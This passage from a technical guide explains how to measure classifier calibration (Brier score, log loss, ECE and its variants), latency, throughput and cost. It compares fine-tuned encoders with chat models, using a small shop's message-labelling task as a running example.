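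Brier score = Σ_b (n_b / N)(c_b − a_b)² − Σ_b (n_b / N)(a_b − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The terms are called calibration (or reliability), resolution and uncertainty. For the shop's model they are:

- Calibration: 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0.10² = 0.0055
- Resolution: 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0.30² = 0.018
- Uncertainty: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

Together the three terms give 0.0055 − 0.018 + 0.16 = 0.1475. Resolution, the term subtracted, measures how far the accuracy in each group is from the average. Half of it comes from the 100 messages at 0.60, where accuracy is 30 points below average. The constant model has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.16. The shop's model scores lower because separating its safer labels from its riskier ones subtracts 0.018, while its overconfidence adds only 0.0055.

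Log loss is another proper scoring rule. For the chosen label, it is

Log loss = −(1/N) × Σ_i [y_i ln c_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − c_i)]

The table compares the two models on all four measures.

| Measure | Shop's model | Always 0.80 | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.07 | 0 | lower |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 | higher |
| Brier score | 0.1475 | 0.16 | lower |
| Log loss | 0.471 | 0.500 | lower |

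Both proper scores can also be computed over all the labels. Log loss becomes the average of −ln q, where q is the probability given to the right label, and pretraining minimises the same quantity for the next token. The Brier score sums the squared errors of all the labels, and Ferrer and Ramos divide that sum by the number of labels. If the parcel message belongs in delivery, its squared error is 0.09 for the chosen label alone, 0.159 for all four labels, and 0.040 after the division. Brier scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same version.

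Log loss penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong label with confidence 0.99 has a squared error of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. At 0.9999, the squared error rises only to 1.00, while the log loss doubles to 9.2. At a confidence of exactly 1, the log loss is infinite. Ferrer and Ramos therefore prefer log loss for high-stakes uses, but it can be a problem when an interface rounds its output. Jev returns probabilities rounded to two decimals, and Iqbal and colleagues found that it gave the right label a probability of exactly zero on between 0.4% and 7% of examples, depending on the dataset. They replaced each zero with 10^−12, which adds 27.6 to that example's log loss. The average then mostly reflects this arbitrary replacement, so the Brier score is more informative for Jev.

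### The case for proper scoring rules

Ferrer and Ramos argue against using calibration measures to compare finished classifiers. A probability is useful because someone acts on it, so the cost of those actions measures its quality. For a yes/no decision, each pair of error costs implies a threshold, as the $1 check and the $5 mistake imply 0.8 for the shop. Ferrer and Ramos show that log loss and the Brier score are both weighted averages of the cost over all possible thresholds, with the Brier score giving less weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. A user who knows the costs should measure the cost directly, and one who doesn't can use a proper score. A separate calibration figure doesn't change which classifier is better in either case.

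Their experiments include classifiers that ECE would rank wrongly. Of two image classifiers tested on the same pictures, one was almost perfectly calibrated after a correction and had a log loss of 0.101, scaled so that always predicting the overall class shares scores 1. The other was uncorrected, and miscalibration accounted for about 20% of its log loss, but its log loss was still lower, at 0.092. ECE also greatly understated the miscalibration of a system on a speech task. The system's ECE was 0.086, but its log loss was 1.97, about twice the score for ignoring the input, and a fitted correction reduced that loss to 0.008.

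The same conflict occurred in Tian and colleagues' test of Llama-2, where stated confidence had the better ECE but the worse Brier score. *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* (Estienne, Vera and colleagues, 2026) finds this disagreement in three of Tian and colleagues' result tables, attributes it to a loss of discrimination, and recommends choosing the system with the lower Brier score.

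A proper score alone doesn't show whether a model is calibrated. Berta and colleagues point out that a lower score can come from better calibration or from better discrimination. Ferrer and Ramos therefore fit a correction and measure how much the score improves. They call this improvement calibration loss. If the shop replaced its three confidence values with the observed shares of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, its Brier score would fall from 0.1475 to 0.142. The calibration loss is the same 0.0055 as before, or about 4% of the original score. It's best to fit the correction on different messages from those used for scoring, because otherwise it partly fits chance variation.

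Ferrer and Ramos go further and write that reporting calibration has no practical role if the user cannot change the system. That seems too strong, because a shop that can't change its model may still want to estimate next month's errors from the average confidence, without labeling the messages. The ICLR Blogposts article shows that this works only if the model is calibrated. Ferrer and Ramos's argument is convincing, though, when the goal is to choose between models.

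### Bins and sample size

The shop's three confidence values made the ECE easy to calculate. With many different values, the result depends on the bins, because a wide bin can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives 100 messages a confidence of 0.82 and gets 92 right, then gives another 100 a confidence of 0.98 and gets 88 right. With a single bin from 0.8 to 1, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.10.

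Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds few messages and its measured accuracy varies by chance. ECE counts every deviation as positive, so the chance variation doesn't cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidence values are all close to 0.80 and spread evenly over ten narrow bins, its expected ECE is about 0.10 with 100 messages, 0.03 with 1,000, and 0.01 with 10,000. An ECE of 0.05 could therefore be good on 100 messages but bad on 10,000.

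For the shop's three groups, a calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.014 by chance on 1,000 messages. The observed 0.07 is well above this, so chance does not explain the overconfidence.

ECESweep is one way to choose the number of bins. It adds bins as long as the share of correct answers rises from each bin to the next, and stops when the bins are so narrow that chance breaks this order. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its measurements.

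No choice of bins fully removes the difficulty. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that true calibration error can't be estimated reliably without some assumption about the model. Suppose every message has a slightly different confidence close to 0.50. Each label might have an even chance of being right, or the labels at each exact confidence value might be always right or always wrong, with the two kinds of value finely mixed. If no value occurs twice in the sample, the two cases look the same, but the average squared calibration error is 0 in the first and about 0.25 in the second. An estimate halfway between them would be off by about 0.125 in both cases, and collecting more messages would not help. The usual assumption is that accuracy changes fairly smoothly as confidence rises, which is reasonable for most classifiers.

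### Alternatives without bins

Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure called rankECE, which sorts the predictions by confidence and compares each with its neighbour:

rankECE = (1/n) × Σ_i (y_i − c_i)(y_{i+1} − c_{i+1})

Two neighbours have nearly the same confidence, so if the model is overconfident at that level, both differences tend to be negative and their product tends to be positive. Chance errors in the two labels are independent, so they cancel out on average. The result approximates the average squared gap, which is the calibration term (0.0055 for the shop's model).

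Unlike binned ECE, rankECE has an expected value of zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. Its expected value also never exceeds the true squared error. For a single sample of 1,000 messages, the result is guaranteed with 95% certainty to be within 0.097 of its expected value, which is far too wide a margin for measuring an error of 0.0055. This guarantee covers the worst case, so typical deviations are probably much smaller.

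SmoothECE replaces the bins with a moving average of the gap between confidence and outcome. It gives the most weight to nearby predictions and sets the width of the smoothing automatically (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025). *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) instead fixes the width at 0.05 to make its results for language models easier to compare with those from bins of that size.

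Smoothing also fixes ECE's sensitivity to tiny changes in confidence. Suppose the constant model's confidence changes to 0.801 for each right label and 0.799 for each wrong one. No confidence value has moved by more than 0.001, but if ECE treats each value as its own group, it jumps from 0 to about 0.32. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) describes such jumps as a discontinuity in ECE. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) starts instead from the distance between a model's predictions and those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model, which is at most 0.001 in this example. Smoothed measures follow that distance, but only loosely. With a width of 0.05, SmoothECE can be up to 21 times as large.

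Another option is to fit a curve that predicts accuracy from confidence, then measure the gap between the confidence and the predicted accuracy. According to *V-ECE* (2026), ordinary ECE already does this with a histogram as the curve. To estimate the average absolute gap, the curve only has to show correctly whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level. In the shop's example, once we know that all three groups are overconfident, subtracting the overall accuracy from the average confidence gives the ECE without any bins.

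### Confidence intervals

An ECE is hard to interpret without a margin of error. For the shop, the standard error of the gap between average confidence and accuracy is about 0.012, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.09. This calculation works only because every group is overconfident, which makes the ECE equal to that gap.

For more complicated cases, researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw many new samples of the same size from the test data, allowing repeats, and calculate the measure on each. The repeats increase the chance variation in each bin, which raises ECE. Iqbal and colleagues found that resampling alone raised it by 0.0005 to 0.014, so they compared each resampled result with a control resampled in the same way. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for the squared version of ECE, and its experiments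 include language models that state their confidence in words.

The Brier score and log loss are simple averages over messages, so resampling doesn't bias them. This is another reason to report one of them alongside ECE.

### Can one model be calibrated for everyone?

All these measures describe a model on a particular set of data. Ferrer and Ramos make this explicit by defining calibration relative to a reference distribution, and note that a classifier can be calibrated for one and miscalibrated for another. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, uses the same point against TypeSafe's claim that Jev returns calibrated probabilities. The argument has four premises:

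1. A model is calibrated for a company if, of the messages it gives probability p, a share p belong to the class in question.
2. Two companies can define that class in the same way and still receive different data.
3. The model returns the same probability to both for the same text and the same instructions.
4. Among the messages with that probability, the share that belong to the class can differ between the companies.

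A model can therefore be calibrated for one company and not for the other, so a provider that tests calibration on its own data can't promise that the model will be calibrated on a customer's data.

Iqbal and colleagues describe a case where this would matter: after a service outage, complaints to a bank rise from one in ten messages to four in ten. Suppose that before the outage, 100 of 1,000 messages are complaints. The model gives a probability of 0.50 to 45 of the complaints and to 45 of the 900 other messages. Half of these 90 messages are complaints, so 0.50 is correct. After the outage, 400 of 1,000 messages are complaints. If the model still gives 0.50 to the same share of complaints and the same share of other messages, it gives 0.50 to 180 complaints and 30 other messages. Now 86% of the messages at 0.50 are complaints, although the model hasn't changed.

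The argument holds for cases like this, but a model can sometimes stay calibrated on different data. If a given text had the same probability of being a complaint at every company, a model that returned exactly that probability would be calibrated for all of them, whatever mix of texts they received. The bank's case is different because some texts are ambiguous. A message such as "Please look at my account" is more likely to be a complaint after an outage, and the model can't tell from the text that there has been one.

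Real models also don't give the exact probability for each text. A model might give a score of 0.70 to two kinds of message, one that belongs to the class 90% of the time and another that belongs 50% of the time. For a company that receives only the second kind, the score would be 20 percentage points too high, even if each kind's rate is the same everywhere.

One reply to Molas is that a company can supply the missing information. If the bank states in its request that 40% of today's messages are complaints, the instructions are no longer the same for every customer, and the model can adjust its probabilities, though it may not. Molas cites posts by users in which Jev gave a fair coin a probability of 0.92 of landing heads, even though "fair" means the probability is 0.5. This evidence is anecdotal and covers only one kind of question, but it suggests that the bank should check whether the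 model adjusts.

The bank can also correct the probabilities afterwards. If old_k is the usual share of class k and new_k is its current share, the corrected probability is

p'_k = p_k × (new_k / old_k) / Σ_j p_j × (new_j / old_j)

The share of complaints has risen by a factor of 4, and the share of other messages has fallen to two thirds of what it was. For a message at 0.50, the correction gives (0.50 × 4) / (0.50 × 4 + 0.50 × 2/3) = 2 / (2 + 0.333) = 0.86, which matches the count above. The correction assumes that only the number of complaints has changed. If customers also word their complaints differently after an outage, the formula is no longer exact.

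The bank may not know the new shares, but it can estimate them without labelling any messages. It starts from the old shares, corrects every probability, and averages the results to get a new estimate. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate stops changing. A general model such as Jev has no training data for the task to supply the old shares, so Iqbal and colleagues used the average of its predictions on a sample of ordinary data.

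They tested this on five public datasets by resampling the examples to change the mix of classes. Before resampling, Jev's ECE was 0.007 and 0.036 on two sets of requests to digital assistants, 0.042 on question types, 0.095 on financial news and 0.279 on hate speech. Moderate changes in the mix mostly raised the ECE of the tested systems by less than 0.015. Averaged over 2,000 simulated changes, Jev's error grew by at most 0.01 more than that of an encoder trained on each task. Stronger changes raised it by about 0.025 on hate speech and question types.

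Molas is right that calibration on one set of data doesn't guarantee calibration on another, but in these tests the task mattered much more than the mix of classes. One likely reason is that most of the probabilities were already close to 0 or 1, where the correction changes little. A correction that raises a complaint's probability from 0.50 to 0.86 would raise a probability of 0.98 only to 0.997.

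The correction without labels reduced Jev's ECE by 0.027 on financial news and 0.018 on hate speech, and had no clear effect on the other three datasets. It worked only when it took the model's own average predictions as the old shares. On financial news, Jev gave the neutral class 41% on average, although 59.5% of the examples were neutral. On these two datasets, using the true shares instead was worse than no correction for every general model. On hate speech, the correction without labels reduced Jev's ECE under the changed mix only from 0.271 to 0.254, whereas a correction that also used labelled examples reduced it to 0.071.

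## Measuring latency and cost

The furniture shop also needs to know how long each label takes and how much it costs. Both depend on more than the model. The same model can answer in 100 milliseconds or in several seconds, depending on the server's distance and load and the length of the messages. A speed figure therefore means little without a description of the test.

### Latency, throughput and the tail

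End-to-end latency is the time from sending a request to receiving the complete answer, and time to first token (TTFT) is the time from sending it to receiving the first piece of output. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives both definitions. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the organisation that publishes internet standards and that has no official status.

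Time to first token (TTFT) matters for a chatbot because the user can start reading when the first token arrives. Software that routes messages needs the whole label before it can act. *Benchmarking Workload Profiles for Large Language Model Serving* (Mondal and Gaikwad, 2026) therefore uses total latency as the main measure for classification, which it describes as having 32 to 2,048 input tokens and 1 to 10 output tokens. Another common chat measure, the average time per token after the first, is undefined for a one-token label.

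Throughput is the number of requests a system completes per second. Suppose the shop sends its 1,000 messages to a model that takes 411 milliseconds per message, GPT-4o's median on AG News. Sending them one at a time takes about seven minutes. Sending them 20 at a time takes about 21 seconds, provided the server doesn't slow down. Throughput rises from 2.4 to 49 messages per second, but the latency of each message stays the same.

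In practice the server usually slows down at some point. Servers process several requests in one batch so that the processor loads the model's weights only once for all of them, but a request may have to wait for others in its batch. According to *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025), increasing throughput typically makes latency worse, and improving latency typically lowers throughput.

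Tail latency is the latency of the slowest requests. The p50, or median, is the delay that half of all requests stay under, and the p99 is the delay that 99% stay under. GPT-4o's p99 on AG News was 1,249 milliseconds, three times its median. An AI agent that calls the classifier 20 times has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of exceeding the p99 at least once.

### Where a one-label request spends its time

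For an answer of n tokens, the latency is roughly

latency = network + queue + prefill + (n − 1) × decode step

*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia et al., 2025) also splits the server's share of latency into scheduling, prefill and decode. When the answer is a single token, the decode term is zero.

The figures in Valdes Gonzalez fit this formula. On AG News, GPT-4o had a median TTFT of 405 milliseconds, out of a total of 411. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used five tokens for each answer. The first took 1,364 of the 1,435 milliseconds, and the other four added about 18 milliseconds each.

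Prefill, in which the model reads the input, was probably only a small part of GPT-4o's 405 milliseconds. The model took 411 milliseconds for news articles, with about 106 input tokens, but only 345 for film reviews, with about 333. If prefill had taken most of the time, the reviews would have been slower. The network, the queue and the provider's other processing probably caused most of the delay. The encoders, which ran on two processor cores, took longer on longer inputs. BERT took 147 milliseconds for single sentences from film reviews, 197 for news articles and 480 for whole reviews.

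Prefill matters more when inputs are long. Giga's *Building a Prefill-First Classifier LLM* describes a classifier for telephone support whose inputs often reach 10,000 tokens and sometimes exceed 60,000. For most classifiers, it is better to treat prefill time as roughly proportional to input length, as Gaikwad does. Agrawal and colleagues write that doubling a prompt from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens quadruples the computation. But only the part that compares every token with every other grows with the square of the length, and it is a small share of the total until the text is very long.

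*PrefillOnly* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time a one-token answer saves. With an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia H100, a request with 2,048 input tokens took 1.5 times as long with 256 output tokens as with one. That ratio is surprisingly small. Each decode step has to read about 16 gigabytes of weights, which takes an H100 about 5 milliseconds, so 255 extra steps should add more than a second to a request running alone, while reading the input should take less than a tenth of a second. The measurement probably comes from a busy server, where many requests share each decode step. A one-token answer would save much more time on an idle server.

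The queue depends on load. Suppose a server handles one message at a time and takes s = 0.1 seconds for each, so it can handle at most ten per second. If messages arrive at random and keep the server busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before processing starts is

wait = s × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ))

At five messages per second, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is 0.05 seconds. The wait rises to 0.45 seconds at nine messages per second and 0.95 seconds at 9.5, although the model does the same work for every message. Batching changes these figures on a real server, but the wait still rises steeply as the load approaches the server's capacity.

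If a classifier's answers are all a single token, the server can predict how long each request will take. Du and colleagues built a system that uses these predictions to run the shortest requests first. It also keeps less data in memory. The system handled up to four times as many requests per second as existing systems without raising the average or p99 latency.

### How to run a latency test

A closed-loop test, which waits for each answer before sending the next request, can easily give a misleading p99. Suppose a server takes 0.1 seconds per message and freezes once for ten seconds during a test of 1,000 messages. A closed-loop test that sends one message at a time records one very slow answer and 999 normal ones, so the p99 is 0.1 seconds.

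In an open-loop test, requests arrive on a schedule that doesn't depend on earlier answers. If a message arrives every 0.2 seconds, 50 arrive during the freeze and about 50 more arrive before the queue clears. About 100 of the 1,000 messages are late, and the p99 is about nine seconds. Customers don't stop writing to the shop when its server freezes, so the open-loop result is the realistic one. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) makes open-loop arrivals the first of its four rules for speed tests, because an overloaded system receives less work in a closed-loop test. MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf speed benchmarks, also uses random arrivals to represent online services.

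A test program can also make a system look slower than it is. *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (Chandrasekar and Kramberger, 2026) shows that many popular tools run as a single process, which can't keep up at high request rates. Requests and answers then queue inside the test program, and the tool counts that wait as part of the model's latency. Spreading the test over several processes fixes this.

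The server also needs time to warm up, because its first requests are slow while it compiles code and allocates memory. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving*, requires at least 100 warm-up requests or 10,000 output tokens, whichever is greater. This rule suits chat, but a classifier with one-token answers would need 10,000 warm-up requests to satisfy it. The draft's other check, sending test requests until their latency varies by less than 10%, is more practical. Liu warns that results from the first minutes can instead look too good, because the server's memory hasn't filled up yet. If a service shuts down when idle, its cold start should be measured separately, since it will delay some real requests.

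Test messages should be as long as real ones and include the instructions and the list of labels. Chat data are a poor substitute because input and output lengths differ between kinds of work. Agrawal and colleagues report that in Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2024, the median coding request had 1,928 input tokens and eight output tokens, while the median conversation had 928 and 41. They also cite evidence that tuning a system for one kind of work can halve its performance on another.

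The test program should run from a fixed location in the same region as the software that will use the labels. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server 6,000 kilometres away adds at least 60 milliseconds to every request. Gaikwad recommends reporting the network's round-trip time separately and requires testers to state whether they measured latency at the client or inside the server.

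Network conditions and provider load also change over time. When Valdes Gonzalez added worked examples to the AG News prompt, the input more than tripled in length, yet GPT-4o's median latency fell from 411 to 332 milliseconds and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1,435 to 1,003. Extra text shouldn't make a model faster, so such changes probably outweighed its effect. Someone comparing two models or prompts should therefore alternate between them and repeat the test at different times of day.

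The shop's 1,000 messages are enough for only a rough p99, because only about ten of them will be slower than it. The measured value could easily be the true 98.4th or 99.5th percentile. This matters when the tail is long, like GPT-4o's on AG News, where the p95 was 0.69 seconds and the p99 was 1.25. If that tail thins out at a steady rate, 1,000 requests could give a p99 anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.5 seconds, while 10,000 would narrow the range to between 1.2 and 1.3. Gaikwad says that 1,000 requests are enough to estimate a p99 within 10%, which is too optimistic for a tail this long.

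Every report of a speed test should state the load. Gaikwad requires a full test to cover at least ten load levels, from 10% of the system's estimated capacity to beyond its limit. Testing across this range shows the highest request rate at which p99 latency still meets the user's limit, which is more useful than a single latency figure.

Caching can make results look better in a test than they would be in real use. The shop's instructions are the same for every message, so a server can store the results of reading them and process only the new text. This saves work in real use too. But if a test repeats the same 50 messages, whole messages may already be in the cache, which would rarely happen in real use. Mondal and Gaikwad ask testers to report how often the cache was used, along with the hardware, the software version, the numerical precision of the weights and any method that restricts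 the output to valid labels. Testers should also state how the server forms batches.

Few published figures come with all this information. Giga reports a median latency of 150 milliseconds and a p99 of 380 for its own fine-tuned model, compared with 450 and 870 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. It doesn't give the input lengths, the request rate or where it took the measurements, so some of the threefold advantage in median latency could come from a closer or less busy server.

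### Calculating the cost

Providers of chat models charge by the token. The cost of a request is

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

In Valdes Gonzalez's test, GPT-4o used an average of 333.11 input tokens and one output token per film review. At $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a million reviews cost $832.78 for input (333.11 × $2.50) and $10 for output, or $842.78 in total. Input accounts for almost 99% of the total, so shortening the instructions would save more than any change to the output.

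A company that runs its own model pays for computing time instead:

cost = seconds per request × (processor cores × price per core-second + GiB of memory × price per GiB-second)

BERT took 0.48 seconds per film review on two virtual processor cores with 2 GiB of memory. A million core-seconds cost $24, and a million GiB-seconds cost $2.50. A million seconds on this machine therefore cost 2 × $24 + 2 × $2.50 = $53, and a million reviews cost 0.48 × $53, or about $25.44.

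The second figure is probably a little low. Valdes Gonzalez uses the median time per request, but the bill depends on the average, which a few slow requests can raise. The calculation also leaves out the cost of training and labelled data, and assumes the company pays only while the model is processing requests.

That last assumption matters most for a small user. If the same machine runs all month, it costs about $137 regardless of how many reviews arrive. GPT-4o would cost the same for about 163,000 reviews, or just under four per minute, so below that rate it is cheaper than an always-on server running BERT. A service that charges only for working time avoids this fixed cost, but it may shut down between requests and make the next user wait for a cold start.

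### Three encoders against two chat models

Valdes Gonzalez compared the three encoders with the two chat models on four public datasets: AG News, IMDB (whole film reviews), SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews) and DBPedia (short descriptions of things in 14 categories, such as companies, athletes and villages). The encoders learned from 25,000 to 560,000 labelled examples per dataset. They ran on the two-core Google cloud machine described above, while the chat models ran on their providers' servers. Valdes Gonzalez made ten warm-up requests and ran every test three times.

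The study measures quality by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The table gives the average F1 over all classes, in percent. The chat models were given no worked examples in these tests. Prices are from January 2026.

| Dataset | Model | F1 | p50 (ms) | p95 (ms) | p99 (ms) | Cost per million |
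|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT | 93.4 | 480 | 1,122 | 1,207 | $25.44 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 92.7 | 235 | 519 | 656 | $12.44 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 94.8 | 622 | 1,467 | 1,699 | $32.98 |
| IMDB | GPT-4o | 96.1 | 345 | 546 | 901 | $842.78 |
| IMDB | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5 | 1,313 | 1,869 | 2,568 | $1,174.95 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 94.4 | 147 | 192 | 227 | $7.79 |
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 93.5 | 98 | 124 | 143 | $5.19 |
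| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 93.6 | 133 | 207 | 249 | $7.07 |
| SST-2 | GPT-4o | 87.0 | 377 | 591 | 1,057 | $192.48 |
| SST-2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.8 | 1,394 | 2,048 | 2,755 | $326.67 |
| AG News | BERT | 94.4 | 197 | 286 | 573 | $10.44 |
| AG News | DistilBERT | 94.1 | 108 | 161 | 516 | $5.73 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 94.6 | 189 | 279 | 485 | $10.00 |
| AG News | GPT-4o | 87.9 | 411 | 694 | 1,249 | $276.00 |
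| AG News | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4 | 1,435 | 2,298 | 4,551 | $440.58 |
| DBPedia | BERT | 99.4 | 203 | 361 | 783 | $10.77 |
| DBPedia | DistilBERT | 99.4 | 133 | 217 | 307 | $7.03 |
| DBPedia | RoBERTa | 99.3 | 206 | 381 | 673 | $10.90 |
| DBPedia | GPT-4o | 96.1 | 406 | 610 | 927 | $463.20 |
| DBPedia | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 | 1,128 | 1,677 | 2,395 | $751.89 |

The best encoder had a higher F1 than either chat model on every dataset except IMDB. The gap on DBPedia may be partly due to the prompt, which asked for "a single digit (0-13)" although four of those labels have two digits.

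The chat models cost between 25 and 107 times as much as the encoders, so even a big price cut would leave the encoders cheaper at high volume. The encoders' latency advantage is much smaller than the abstract suggests. Only three of the 24 pairs of an encoder and a chat model show a tenfold difference in median latency, and all three involve Claude Sonnet 4.5. On IMDB, GPT-4o's median of 345 milliseconds was lower than BERT's 480, and its p95 was less than half of BERT's. The encoders would probably have been much faster on a graphics processor, but that would also have changed their cost.

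Valdes Gonzalez also describes the encoders' delays as more predictable. Their p99 was usually lower, but a lower p99 doesn't by itself make delays more predictable. DistilBERT's p99 on AG News was nearly five times its median, compared with three times for GPT-4o.

Worked examples in the prompt had mixed results:

| Dataset | Model | F1 without and with examples | Cost per million without and with examples |
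|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | GPT-4o | 96.1, 96.2 | $843, $1,538 |
| IMDB | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5, 96.5 | $1,175, $2,120 |
| SST-2 | GPT-4o | 87.0, 90.5 | $192, $387 |
| SST-2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.8, 94.4 | $327, $600 |
| AG News | GPT-4o | 87.9, 89.7 | $276, $904 |
| AG News | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4, 90.6 | $441, $1,272 |
| DBPedia | GPT-4o | 96.1, 97.1 | $463, $1,903 |
| DBPedia | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8, 98.4 | $752, $2,702 |

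The examples improved Claude Sonnet 4.5 enough to match BERT on SST-2, but made it slightly worse on AG News and DBPedia, where they also raised its cost about threefold or more. A shop should therefore test whether examples help on its own messages before adding them to its prompt.

Valdes Gonzalez also combines F1, cost and latency in a utility formula, and concludes that a fine-tuned encoder should be the default when the labels are fixed. The cost figures support this for a company with high volume and plenty of labelled data. But neither chat model is current, so the quality and latency results are weak evidence about the models a company would choose between today.

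### Airbnb's test under a 200-millisecond limit

Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, report a test with more recent models on a real task at Airbnb. Before content goes online, the classifier checks whether it breaks Airbnb's rules on transparent pricing and payment. Airbnb calls the classifier thousands of times per minute and needs each answer within 200 milliseconds. False alarms are harmful because they block legitimate content.

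The engineers fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, an open-weight Google model with 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of examples. They then compared it with other models on 10,000 weighted examples kept out of training. All the models received the same instructions of about 400 words. The open-weight models ran on a single Nvidia GPU, and the proprietary ones ran through their providers' APIs.

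Fine-tuning raised Gemma's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902. Its median latency was 35 milliseconds and its p99 was about 85 milliseconds, well within the limit. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had medians of about 900 milliseconds and p99s of several seconds, even with little reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, for an F1 of 0.88. Of the models Airbnb hadn't trained, TypeSafe's Jev was the most accurate that answered in under 100 milliseconds.

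The F1 comparison slightly favours models that return a score. For these models, including Airbnb's own, the engineers tried every threshold on the test data and reported the best F1. GPT-6.1 Sol returned only a verdict, so it had a single result. With 10,000 examples, the advantage from choosing the threshold this way is probably small, and Gibson and Elmalaha found nearly the same ranking with other measures. The best F1 does not measure calibration, since it depends only on how the scores rank the examples.

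The engineers also tested the untrained models with a longer prompt, 2,700 words with worked examples and common false alarms. The proprietary generative models gained one to three points, enough to roughly match the fine-tuned model, but became slower. The models that were fast enough for the task gained little and remained well behind the fine-tuned model.

The latency figures are not directly comparable with those of Valdes Gonzalez. Airbnb timed requests at its own gateway and used a GPU, whereas Valdes Gonzalez timed the encoders from the client and ran them on two CPU cores. Still, the difference between 35 and 900 milliseconds is too large to be explained by where the requests were timed, unless the providers' servers were extremely far away or overloaded.

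Gibson and Elmalaha calculated costs from list prices in October 2026. For proprietary models with a caching discount, they assumed that 71% of the input would qualify. This was more than they observed, so it favoured those models. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were cheaper than a dedicated graphics processor only below about 15 to 30 requests per minute. At 3,000 requests per minute, they would therefore cost the same as 100 to 200 such processors, while Airbnb's small model can handle thousands of requests per minute on one. Jev and GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, cost nearly five times as much as the processor. The longer prompt quadrupled Jev's cost, because TypeSafe gives no discount for cached input.

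These results come from a company testing a model it built with its own tools, on data that outsiders can't check. They are strong evidence for fine-tuning a small model when a company has one stable task, many labelled examples and constant traffic. The furniture shop has none of these. Even if it received 1,000 messages a day, that would be only about 0.7 per minute, far below the rate at which a dedicated processor would pay for itself.

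## Judging confidence, speed and price together

The shop now has a calibration error, a delay and a price for each model, and no model is likely to be best on all three. The shop can discard any model that is worse than another on every measure, combine the measures into a single score, or convert them all into money.

### The Pareto frontier

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. In Valdes Gonzalez's AG News test, RoBERTa was more accurate, faster and cheaper than BERT, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so someone who cares only about those measures has no reason to choose any of the three. DistilBERT was slightly less accurate than RoBERTa but faster and cheaper, so the two form the frontier.

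On the IMDB film reviews, every model stays on the frontier because each step up in accuracy, from DistilBERT through BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, also costs more. Valdes Gonzalez concludes that encoders dominate prompted chat models in the vast majority of situations. In the strict sense of "dominate", this is true on the other three datasets but not on IMDB.

The frontier doesn't show whether GPT-4o's extra 2.7 points of F1 over BERT are worth 33 times the price. It also doesn't take into account the size of a lead. On SST-2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with worked examples misses the frontier because its F1 is 0.01 points below BERT's. If its F1 were 0.02 points higher, it would be on the frontier despite costing 77 times as much as BERT. Adding calibration as a fourth measure would usually put more models on the frontier, since a model that leads on any one measure stays on it.

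### A single score

The utility formula that Valdes Gonzalez uses to rank the models is:

U = (F1 / cost) × exp(−p50 / τ)

Here τ is the user's tolerance for delay. Each additional τ milliseconds of median latency divides the score by about 2.7. With τ at 500 milliseconds, F1 as a fraction and cost in dollars per million reviews, the IMDB results are:

| Model | F1 / cost | exp(−p50 / 500) | 100 × U |
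|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.9343 / 25.44 = 0.0367 | 0.383 | 1.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9611 / 842.78 = 0.00114 | 0.502 | 0.06 |

BERT scores about 25 times higher than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o is more accurate and faster. Cost decides the ranking because it varies almost a hundredfold among the five models, from $12 to $1,175, while F1 varies only from 92.7 to 96.5. Even if GPT-4o made no mistakes, its score would still round to 0.06. The latency term would put GPT-4o ahead of BERT only if τ were below about 39 milliseconds.

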